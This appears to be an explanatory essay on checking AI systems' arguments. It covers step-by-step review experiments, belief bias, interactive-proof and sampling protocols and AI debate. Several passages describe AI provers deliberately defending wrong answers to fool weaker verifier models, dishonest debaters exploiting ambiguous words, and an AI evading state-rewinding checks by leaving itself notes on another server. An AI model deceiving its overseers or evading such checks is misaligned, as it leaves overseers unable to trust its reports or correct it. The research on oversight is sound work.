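In the best result for depth 2, ten of the eleven claims the judges accepted were true. That precision would suit an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, but Ought chose the settings for the first two rows after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. Settings chosen this way usually do worse on new cases. Even without that problem, eleven claims are so few that the 95% confidence interval for long-run precision extends down to 59%. Under the other two settings for depth 2, four in ten of the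 accepted claims were false. An overseer who rejected every claim would have had an accuracy of 0.51.

Ought calls the method brittle. It found that judges varied widely on the same step and tended to believe what they read, with average estimates mostly above 50% even for false claims. The judgements still distinguished false claims from true ones to some extent. Nine of the trees for false claims had a step where the 25th percentile of the judgements was below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims.

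Low recall would be a bigger problem for longer arguments. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, and 42% of the trees for true claims passed. If steps pass or fail independently and are all equally hard, each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims with 20-step arguments would pass. To accept half of them, each step would have to pass about 97% of the time. Ought hopes that larger trees will have simpler steps, which judges would get right more often, but the steps would have to become much easier to offset the larger number of them.

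### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought examined the errors made under the setting in the third row of the table. It lists nine false acceptances, though the precision and accuracy it reports for that setting imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that part of the claim lacked evidence. Ought also lists overly complex steps as a cause in eight.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were roughly these:

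- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The quotes all fit the claim, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges could have noticed the gap between the quotes and the claim without knowing the film or the review, because everything they needed was in the step itself, but they missed it. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point it out, because the reviewer never wrote "I am not talking about the politics".

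In another tree, the missing information was outside the step. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and it was supported by quotes in which a reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was insulting immature adults, and elsewhere the review mentions that one of them has finished college. A judge who saw only the quotes could reasonably think the claim more likely than not, though the whole review made it very unlikely. The rebuttal quotes were limited to about 200 characters, and the details that revealed the activists' ages were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000.

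Ought's proposed remedy is to let the second expert rebut in her own words. For the banned film, one sentence would probably have been enough. For the activists, she could have written that they are too old for high school, but the judge would then have had to trust her or read more of the review. Ought had not tried this remedy when it published the results.

The twelve rejections of true claims had other causes. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of them, and a capable AI might make fewer such mistakes. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review has a long passage about the rude people a film's heroine puts up with, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her novel. The passage as a whole is clearly favourable to the film, but hardly any sentence in it is evidence of that by itself.

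### Can people separate form from belief?

Ought's judges had no prior opinion about the claims, but people overseeing an AI often will. Psychologists were studying how prior opinions affect the way people check inferences long before language models existed.

The classic experiment is by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, from 1983. They gave people syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Some of the conclusions were believable and some weren't. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives a pair of arguments of the type that such studies use, here slightly reworded:

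- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid. In a world where some cigarettes are cheap but only expensive cigarettes are addictive, both premises of the first argument would be true, but its conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette. People often accept the first argument, whose conclusion they already believe, and usually reject the second.

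According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, participants in the 1983 study accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this effect was weaker. The stronger effect is also the more dangerous one for an overseer, who would usually accept a bad argument for a plausible falsehood.

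Later studies have found the same bias, though its strength varies. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged 99% of syllogisms correctly when logic and belief agreed. When the two conflicted, they judged 55% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had been told to consider only the information in the problem. An earlier study cited there for comparison had found 97% and 43%. The difference was smaller in *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, where people correctly judged 70% of syllogisms with believable content and 63% of those with unbelievable content.

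Psychologists disagree about what causes the bias. People may become worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they have opinions about the conclusion, or they may tell them apart just as well but require less evidence of validity when they believe the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how an analysis that separates these possibilities cast doubt on earlier theories, because the apparent loss of ability may have come from unsuitable statistics. If people only lower their standards, an overseer could compensate by requiring more confidence from reviewers when a conclusion is plausible, but this would not restore a lost ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

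It is unclear how far these results apply to arguments an AI would write. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes a common criticism that the research has concentrated on classical syllogisms and neglected everyday reasoning. Most of the participants were also not trained logicians, whereas a scheme like Barstad's could select and train its reviewers.

The research does support his wish to keep reviewers ignorant of the topic. Replacing the nouns with letters would go further, since reviewers judging "no A are B, some C are B, so some A are not C" have no beliefs about the content to interfere with their check of the inference. But a reviewer who sees only letters can't notice an ambiguous word, such as "dose" in the dosing argument. It would therefore be sensible to have some reviewers check the inference using letters and others check the original wording for ambiguity.

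Replacing reviewers with software that predicts their judgments doesn't remove the bias either, because accurate predictions would include the reviewers' mistakes. The scoring function would have to correct for those mistakes, for example by giving more weight to people who do well on syllogisms with known answers.

### The same bias in language models

A weaker AI model could also do the reviewing, but language models have shown a similar bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarizes several experiments on this bias. In a 2024 experiment, models that had to choose between plausible and implausible conclusions tended to choose the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. A 2025 study found the bias beyond syllogisms, in a range of rules from propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

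In 2026 the problem was the subject of a task at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams work on the same language-processing problem. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, the data consisted of 960 syllogisms in four equal groups: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, invalid and unbelievable. The organisers scored each system by its accuracy and its content effect, CE, a measure of how much its answers depended on believability:

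Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

One of the entries, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, had limited ability to judge syllogisms and a high content effect. It did better at translating each syllogism into logical formulas for a theorem prover, a program that then determined whether the conclusion followed. The prover uses only the formulas, so believability can affect the result only through the translation. But the translation can go wrong in other ways. For example, "all A are B" implies that some A exist in Aristotle's logic but not in modern logic, so some syllogisms are valid only under Aristotle's reading.

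Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried to remove the bias through training. They generated syllogisms by rule and trained a model on them with a penalty for letting plausibility influence its answers. The competition covered 12 languages, and some problems included irrelevant premises.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* criticises the competition's scoring formula for punishing good systems too much for small content effects, which can be statistical noise in a small sample. If the content effect is measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect, but only 56 with an effect of one point. Qwen 3 4B is also tiny compared with the best current models, so they may not be as biased. The result matters more for schemes in which a small trusted model checks a large untrusted one.

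### Can every argument be divided?

Reviewing arguments one step at a time would be of little use, even with perfect reviewers, if important arguments couldn't be split into steps small enough to judge. Researchers have debated whether arguments can be split this way mostly under the name "factored cognition", the idea that people can do difficult mental work by dividing it into self-contained tasks.

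John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and one of the sharpest critics, argues that anyone who has worked at a company knows how badly people divide up mental work. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law will usually produce a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law herself. People have had a financial incentive to solve this problem for centuries, and he sees no good general solution. He calls his critique a deliberately one-sided rant and says his considered opinions are usually kinder.

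Another participant in that discussion gave an example from engineering. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with a chip was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. People who each knew only their own component wouldn't have thought of these solutions. The same can happen when people review an argument one step at a time. One reviewer may correctly confirm that the laser meets its specification, while nobody is asked whether the specification is right.

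Wentworth also cites an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that one person could solve in 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes on to someone who had never seen the puzzle. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 programmers, and their code still had a one-line bug at the end. The line set the first digit of a number to "False", which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the program is supposed to do with that digit.

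The relay is weak evidence about dividing problems in general. Ought points out that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice, and that it made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted beforehand that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems because explaining things to others takes so long, though he was more optimistic about 30 minutes. He also thinks AI systems would divide work better than companies do, because copies of one model have fewer conflicting interests than employees, and every copy can use a good procedure for cooperating once someone has worked it out.

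Wentworth replied that most people in bureaucracies mean well too, and that good intentions don't prevent the failures he has in mind. In a large hierarchy, people pass on the answers they find convincing, which aren't necessarily correct. Argument networks face a version of this problem even if every reviewer is honest. An AI that searches for high-scoring networks will find ones with mistakes that reviewers don't notice, and in a long enough argument it may be infeasible for anyone to locate the error.

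Another objection is that people can't put some knowledge into steps at all. *Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, quotes a version that Shah described on a podcast. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan saw the answers to very hard problems at once, and if he couldn't explain how he reached them, nobody could have divided the work among ordinary people. The essay adds that however finely people divide a task, someone still has to judge the last piece whole, by a process inside her own head.

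But an overseer only needs to divide the work of checking an answer, not the work of finding it. Other mathematicians later proved many of Ramanujan's formulas step by step, without his intuition, and found that a few of his claims were wrong. Barstad similarly replies that an AI doesn't have to explain how it reached a conclusion if it can search through a great many arguments and find another one that people can follow. The network doesn't have to be efficient either. It would be acceptable for reviewing some code to take far longer than writing it, since software would predict most of the judgements.

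This reply is strong for mathematics, where a result often has a short, checkable proof even if it is unclear how the result was discovered. It is weaker for claims like the one about the favourable film review, where the evidence is the combined effect of many details. Doctors, engineers and ward nurses rely on a lot of knowledge of this kind. An AI might find other evidence for the same claim that is easier to check piece by piece, but such evidence may not exist.

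Barstad accepts that most arguments may not fit into a network, but thinks a small fraction could be enough. Wentworth's answer to such hopes is that making AI safe involves a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't divide is enough to spoil the result. Which of them is right depends on what the overseer needs. If she can do without an answer whenever the AI fails to produce a checkable argument, she loses only that answer when a claim can't be divided. But if she has to decide whether a system is safe to release, and the case for it includes a claim nobody can break down, somebody will have to judge that claim whole.

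## How many facts must a checker verify when the reasoning can be checked cheaply?

Suppose an AI's argument divides completely into steps that a computer can check and questions of fact that only a person or a database can answer. Checking the steps takes little effort, but the overseer still has to ask some of the questions. Computer scientists have worked out how many for arguments in the form of a computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer, she has to ask nearly all the questions. If the conclusion would still hold with a fair share of the answers wrong, fewer than a hundred questions may be enough, however long the argument is.

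### Checking a calculation without repeating it

In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, while even the cleverest prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a random test for checking the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose a prover claims that the product of A and B is C. The verifier picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, computes B × *t*, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C × *t*. If C is the right product, the two results are always equal. The test takes at most three million multiplications.

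For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The prover claims that the product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), but the last number should be 12. There are four possible choices of *t*:

| *t* | A × (B × *t*) | C × *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fail |
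| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fail |

Half the choices of *t* expose the error, and at least half expose any wrong product. If C has a wrong number in some column, changing the matching entry of *t* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't agree both times. The probability of a wrong product passing 20 tests is therefore below one in a million, and the tests take at most 60 million multiplications in total.

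The test doesn't check whether the numbers in A and B are right, just as the nurses who verified a dose didn't check the patient's weight.

Interactive proofs can check far more than multiplication. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a fast verifier can check the answer by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The full winning strategy may be far too large to write down, but a prover can still convince a verifier in a fairly short conversation that it exists.

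The proof of the theorem turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas also work for other numbers. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, "*x* or *y*" equals −7, which has no meaning in logic. The prover's claims then become claims about polynomials, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. If the degree is 10, they agree at no more than ten, so checking a point chosen at random from a million exposes a false claim at least 99.999% of the time.

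### When the calculation has to ask somebody

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider an AI that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be right, and only a human can judge whether it is. We can describe the review as a program that asks an expert, called the oracle, about each passage and combines the answers. In the argument that the contract is sound, the program's steps are the structure and the expert's answers are the content.

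Shamir's proof doesn't work for a program like this. A computer stores a passage as a string of zeros and ones, but the proof would require the verifier to ask the expert about a "passage" whose third digit is 7. No such passage exists, so the expert has no answer. A cleverer proof wouldn't help in general, because Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that the theorem itself almost certainly fails if the prover and verifier can both consult an oracle whose answers are random.

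A result "relativises" if it holds no matter which oracle the parties consult. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, but nobody can write human judgement as a formula, so a verifier can't use a method that needs one. Guan and colleagues add that we don't know what future AI systems will be able to do, and a guarantee that holds for every oracle doesn't require that knowledge.

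This is a rule of thumb for tasks that involve human judgement. The classical theorems apply unchanged to purely formal tasks, and some researchers train models to prove their own answers in this way. A second AI that argues against the first can restore the full power of Shamir's theorem for any oracle, but only if one of the two is honest. If there is only one prover and it may be lying, the overseer has to rely on her own questions to the oracle.

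### Why some conclusions depend on every answer

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. They trace results of this kind to a 1988 paper by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser. They note that the result holds even if the verifier only has to withstand dishonest provers with limited computing power.

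Intuitively, if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. For example, a prover might correctly claim that all 10,000 of a hospital's weight records are in kilograms. If the verifier always accepts this claim after asking the oracle about 100 records, or 1% of them, there must be at least one record that it asks about no more than 1% of the time.

Now imagine a second hospital that is identical except that this one record is in pounds. The claim is false there, but a lying prover can send the same messages the honest prover sent in the first hospital. The verifier will notice only if it asks about that record, so it accepts the false claim at least 99% of the time. To reduce that rate to 5%, it would have to ask about 9,500 of the 10,000 records.

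The reasoning is the same in both hospitals, so checking it more carefully can't help. For claims like this one, checking structure therefore can't replace checking content.

### Sampling the answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. For example, a program might ask 10,000 patients whether a drug helped them and report the majority view. If 7,000 would say yes, a prover has to misreport at least 2,000 answers, or 20%, to stop the program from reporting a majority for yes. A checker can easily detect that many false answers by sampling.

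Suppose an output can be false only if more than a fraction *e* of the answers are wrong. If the output is false, a randomly chosen answer is right with probability below 1 − *e*, and the verifier's chance of missing every wrong answer in *k* independent random checks is below (1 − *e*)^*k*. For *e* = 5%, this bound is 5.1% with 58 checks and 4.8% with 59, so 59 checks are enough to catch a false output at least 95% of the time.

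| Share of answers that must be wrong (*e*) | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so the same 59 checks work for a thousand answers or a billion, as long as the output can be false only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong.

But the prover has to fix all its answers before the verifier chooses which to check. Otherwise it can base its conclusion on false answers and give true ones whenever the verifier asks. The verifier also has to confirm that the fixed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. This is now possible, because a program that reads its answers from a list no longer needs an oracle, and the classical methods apply to it again. The protocol therefore goes as follows:

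1. The prover commits to a list with an answer to every question.
2. It proves that the program, given this list, reaches the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, puts the same questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Step 2 covers the whole structure, while step 3 covers only a sample of the content.

Chen and colleagues give two ways to stop the prover from changing its list. In the first, which uses cryptography, the prover computes a short fingerprint of the list, which will no longer match if it later changes an entry. The verifier then needs to ask the oracle 2/*e* questions, or 40 if *e* is 5%, to have less than a one in seven chance of missing every wrong answer. It can repeat the protocol to reduce this chance further. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. The second method works even against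 a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work, and it must ask more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with saving and restoring the AI's state, which is possible with a computer program but not with a person. The verifier lets the AI work out its whole list of answers, saves its state, and asks for entry 17. Then it restores the saved state and asks for entry 4,002. The restored AI has no trace of the earlier question, so its answer can't depend on which other entries the verifier checks. This gives the same protection as if the AI had written down the whole list in advance.

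Resetting the AI between questions works only if the overseer controls the machine and restores everything the AI can write to. If the AI can leave itself a note on another server, it can remember the earlier questions and adapt its answers. An AI agent with internet access would have many places to leave such a note.

One reason to avoid cryptography is that it rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is putting under increasing scrutiny. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. They also mention a much faster method for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty much of today's encryption relies on. That method works only if the results against the hypothesis are correct. The rewinding prover was also about twice as fast as the prover of a leading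 cryptographic system in a test on a standard computation without an oracle.

They also tried the protocol on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that took only six pixels of a digit as input and classified whether it looked like, say, a 5. Given six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. The program queried the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image and took the majority answer. The number of queries ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

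The verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions at every program size, with a range of 74 to 80. Around 31% of the answers would have to change to alter the program's output. By the sampling formula, 77 checks would miss that many wrong answers less than once in two trillion tries. The verifier saved questions at every size but saved time only in programs with more than about seven million questions, because looking up the classifier's answers took almost no time. The number of questions would matter much more if each answer came from a human expert.

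The test shows that the protocol takes the expected amount of work, but gives little evidence of how many realistic tasks would suit it. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which a 256-question program accepted the right digit by a comfortable margin. The reported runs used honest provers, so they didn't test the protection against lies, which rests on the mathematical proof. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier didn't really need a prover here, since it could have estimated the majority itself by asking about a similar number of pixel sets. The protocol becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions.

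### When one question is enough

Chen and colleagues also show that the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question if a low-degree polynomial gives all the oracle's answers. This works even if a single wrong answer would change the conclusion. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. If any answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. The verifier asks the oracle for the value at a random point and almost certainly finds the difference.

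A standard method extends any database to such a polynomial, so this might work for an AI that answers questions from a large fixed archive. Somebody would have to provide the polynomial's values at points that match no record, and computing one from scratch generally means going through the whole archive. No such polynomial is known for human judgement, so an expert still can't answer a question about a passage whose third digit is 7.

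### Which real arguments are robust?

The overseer therefore needs robustness when she relies on human judgement. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect this, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes when a few of their answers change isn't very meaningful. This is convincing for a survey, but "no child gets a toxic dose" is meaningful even though a single record can refute it. The overseer can make the claim easier to check by weakening it. If she reweighs 59 children chosen at random and finds no wrong entry, she has good evidence that at least 95% of the entries are right, but in a hospital with 10,000 records that could still leave 500 wrong weights.

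Another suggestion is to make a task robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps less than one might expect when the conclusion depends on every premise. If an argument has 100 essential premises and nine people are asked about each, there are 900 answers, but five wrong answers about the same premise are enough to make the conclusion false. Those five are 0.56% of the answers, so the sampling formula requires 538 checks for a 95% chance of detecting at least one of them. Asking one person about each of the 100 premises would be quicker.

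Asking more people each question doesn't change this, because a prover still only has to misreport a bare majority of the answers on one premise, which is about one answer in 200. Engineers have better ways than simple repetition to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether similar theorems could turn fragile arguments in ordinary language into stable ones.

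Redundancy also works only if people make different mistakes. If each of nine people is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is wrong on less than one question in a thousand. If they are all wrong about the same questions, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time. In the experiments on belief bias, most participants accepted the same kind of invalid argument, so a majority vote would usually have accepted it too.

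The protocols treat the oracle's answer as correct by definition, so they can't detect a mistake that the experts share. If they all believe a harmful contract clause is harmless, a prover that faithfully reports their opinion will pass every check.

Some arguments can withstand an error at any step but one. Suppose a program first asks which drug a hospital uses and then asks 500 questions about that drug. If the prover names the wrong drug, it can answer all 500 questions truthfully and still reach a false conclusion. A verifier that checks 59 answers at random would check the first one only about one time in nine. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one step like this, for instance when someone has to define a vague problem before collecting evidence on it.

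An overseer who knows where the fragile point is can check it every time and sample the rest. The weak version of the proposal is most useful here, because the argument's structure shows her which answer to check herself. But she has to find all such points and estimate *e* correctly for the rest. If she assumes that a false conclusion needs 5% of the answers to be wrong when 0.1% is enough, her 59 checks may find a wrong answer only 6% of the time.

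For the handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues could calculate the robustness exactly because the program only counted votes. It is much less clear how anyone would measure robustness for a legal opinion or a safety argument. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and they point out a more basic limit. Their verifier already has the program and only lacks the resources to run it, but for many tasks people want to give to a stronger AI, nobody can write down in advance which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

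### Checkers who make mistakes

So far the verifier has carried out every check perfectly, as an algorithm would. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

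Suppose the organiser's ten-session schedule has 100 requirements and she wants to accept a faulty schedule no more than 5% of the time. If only one requirement fails, a random check finds it 1% of the time. If she never makes mistakes, she needs 299 passed checks, as in the table above. If she carries out only 90% of her checks correctly, each pass is weaker evidence and she needs 332.

Each check is also another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If every slip leads to a rejection, a faultless schedule passes all 332 checks with a probability of 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion. This is the worst case, since some slips will do no harm, but it means that under this model she isn't guaranteed to accept a good schedule. If she made no mistakes, she could find out whether a schedule is good by checking each of the 100 requirements once.

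The limit on accepting false claims sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on rejecting true claims sets a maximum. Sometimes no number satisfies both. Zhang and colleagues give an example where one does, using Freivalds' test on 20-by-20 matrices. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, and they assume that a person does each test correctly about 99% of the time. The table gives the guaranteed limits, including two that follow from their formulas for four and six tests.

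| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four tests | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six tests | 1.6% | 89.4% |

Only five tests meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices directly would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes, but in the model she makes one about 6% of the time. The small tests' advantage depends on that assumption and disappears if direct multiplication is half as demanding. Nobody has measured these error rates in people.

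The rule of rejecting after one failed check is also stricter than it needs to be. An organiser who found a clash would probably check it again before rejecting the schedule. Rechecking a few failures takes little effort and would save many good schedules, though she might sometimes dismiss a real clash.

She may also want to follow up on entries that look suspicious, since she may well find a clash much sooner that way than by drawing requirements at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee, because the AI's answers might steer her suspicions. If she draws a requirement at random in one round out of five and follows her suspicions in the others, she needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

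Their simulations with language models tested a looser review, in which the verifier could challenge anything and had no acceptance threshold. Haiku 4.5 had favoured right answers on GPQA Diamond but not on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Other pairs of models were more selective. When GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond, it accepted 54% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers, but also 37% of its wrong ones.

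Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. They gave the prover, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the correct answer to each of the 198 questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6%. When they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

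Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same set of questions, so the deliberate lies fooled it less often. That comparison rests on only 47 honest mistakes. It also probably overstates Haiku's ability to detect lies, because Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it but had to lie about all 198, including those easy enough for Haiku to answer without help. The test covered only two styles of deception, and the chance that Haiku's challenges would expose a false answer was unknown, so a prover better at deception might have fooled it far more often.

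## Can an opposing AI lead the overseer to the faulty step?

An overseer who samples from 10,000 weight records will probably miss a single one recorded in pounds. But if a second AI points out the wrong record, the overseer only has to check that one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions that people can't judge directly.

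In a debate, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. Debates are used during training, and afterwards people can use the trained AI's first answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

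### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose two AIs are debating how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one of them, Alice, says seven. Under a protocol that Irving and colleagues describe, she has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split that one too.

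| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules for Bob. That is the only fact about primes the judge had to check. Until then, the judge only confirmed that each pair of counts added up to the count before it, which is a check of structure. Alice could have hidden her extra prime somewhere else, but Bob could still have found it, because when two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If she had answered six, the correct total, she could have given the right count at every split, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Narrowing a range of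 a trillion numbers down to one takes 40 splits, and the judge still checks only that one number.

Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In another example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather, because each does best by raising the deciding point. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both sides argue well, that line shows which answer would win overall.

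Irving and colleagues study which problems debate can settle by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm. If one AI supplies a solution, the algorithm can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. If a second AI can reply, the algorithm can settle whether the first AI has a statement to which the second has no good answer. Each further turn adds another layer of move and reply, as in a board game. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers for a single prover.

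*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge also needs to read very little of the debate. For any problem debate can settle, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But these results assume that the AIs have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. Irving and colleagues present theirs as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

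### What the judge takes on trust

In the debate about primes, nobody checked Alice's count for 1 to 8. The judge accepted it because Bob didn't dispute it. In debate, an opponent's silence replaces most content checks, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether the opponent would have objected to a false claim.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran with human experts at OpenAI in 2019. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it. They argue that this assumption only has to hold once training has worked. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy, both AIs do best by being honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge would have ruled between two liars.

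Training may not produce AIs that are reliably honest and able to expose lies. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest AI no reason to become slightly more honest. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both AIs learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again. The two AIs must also be about equally capable, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of the same model solves that problem, but copies share their mistakes. If both wrongly believe that hospital staff always enter weights in kilograms, neither will object when an argument relies on that premise.

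The judge may not even understand the claims. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says she has found the first mistake. Bob narrows the dispute to four statements:

1. Any free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of some forgetful functor.
2. Only one such forgetful functor exists.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. Only one free functor from sets to groups exists.

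Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the fourth follows from the others, so Alice loses. She can't reject an earlier statement instead, because she has already said that the fourth was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might hide a flaw in a step that merely looks logical. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges missed such flaws even when they had all the information they needed.

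Debate is also awkward when the evidence consists of many small details, as it did for some of those reviews. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works if the details combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general.

### Cross-examination

In the OpenAI debates, experts argued about tricky physics questions before judges who had ten minutes to decide. The aim was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. At first, dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions. When Barnes and colleagues made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, the dishonest ones exploited ambiguous words.

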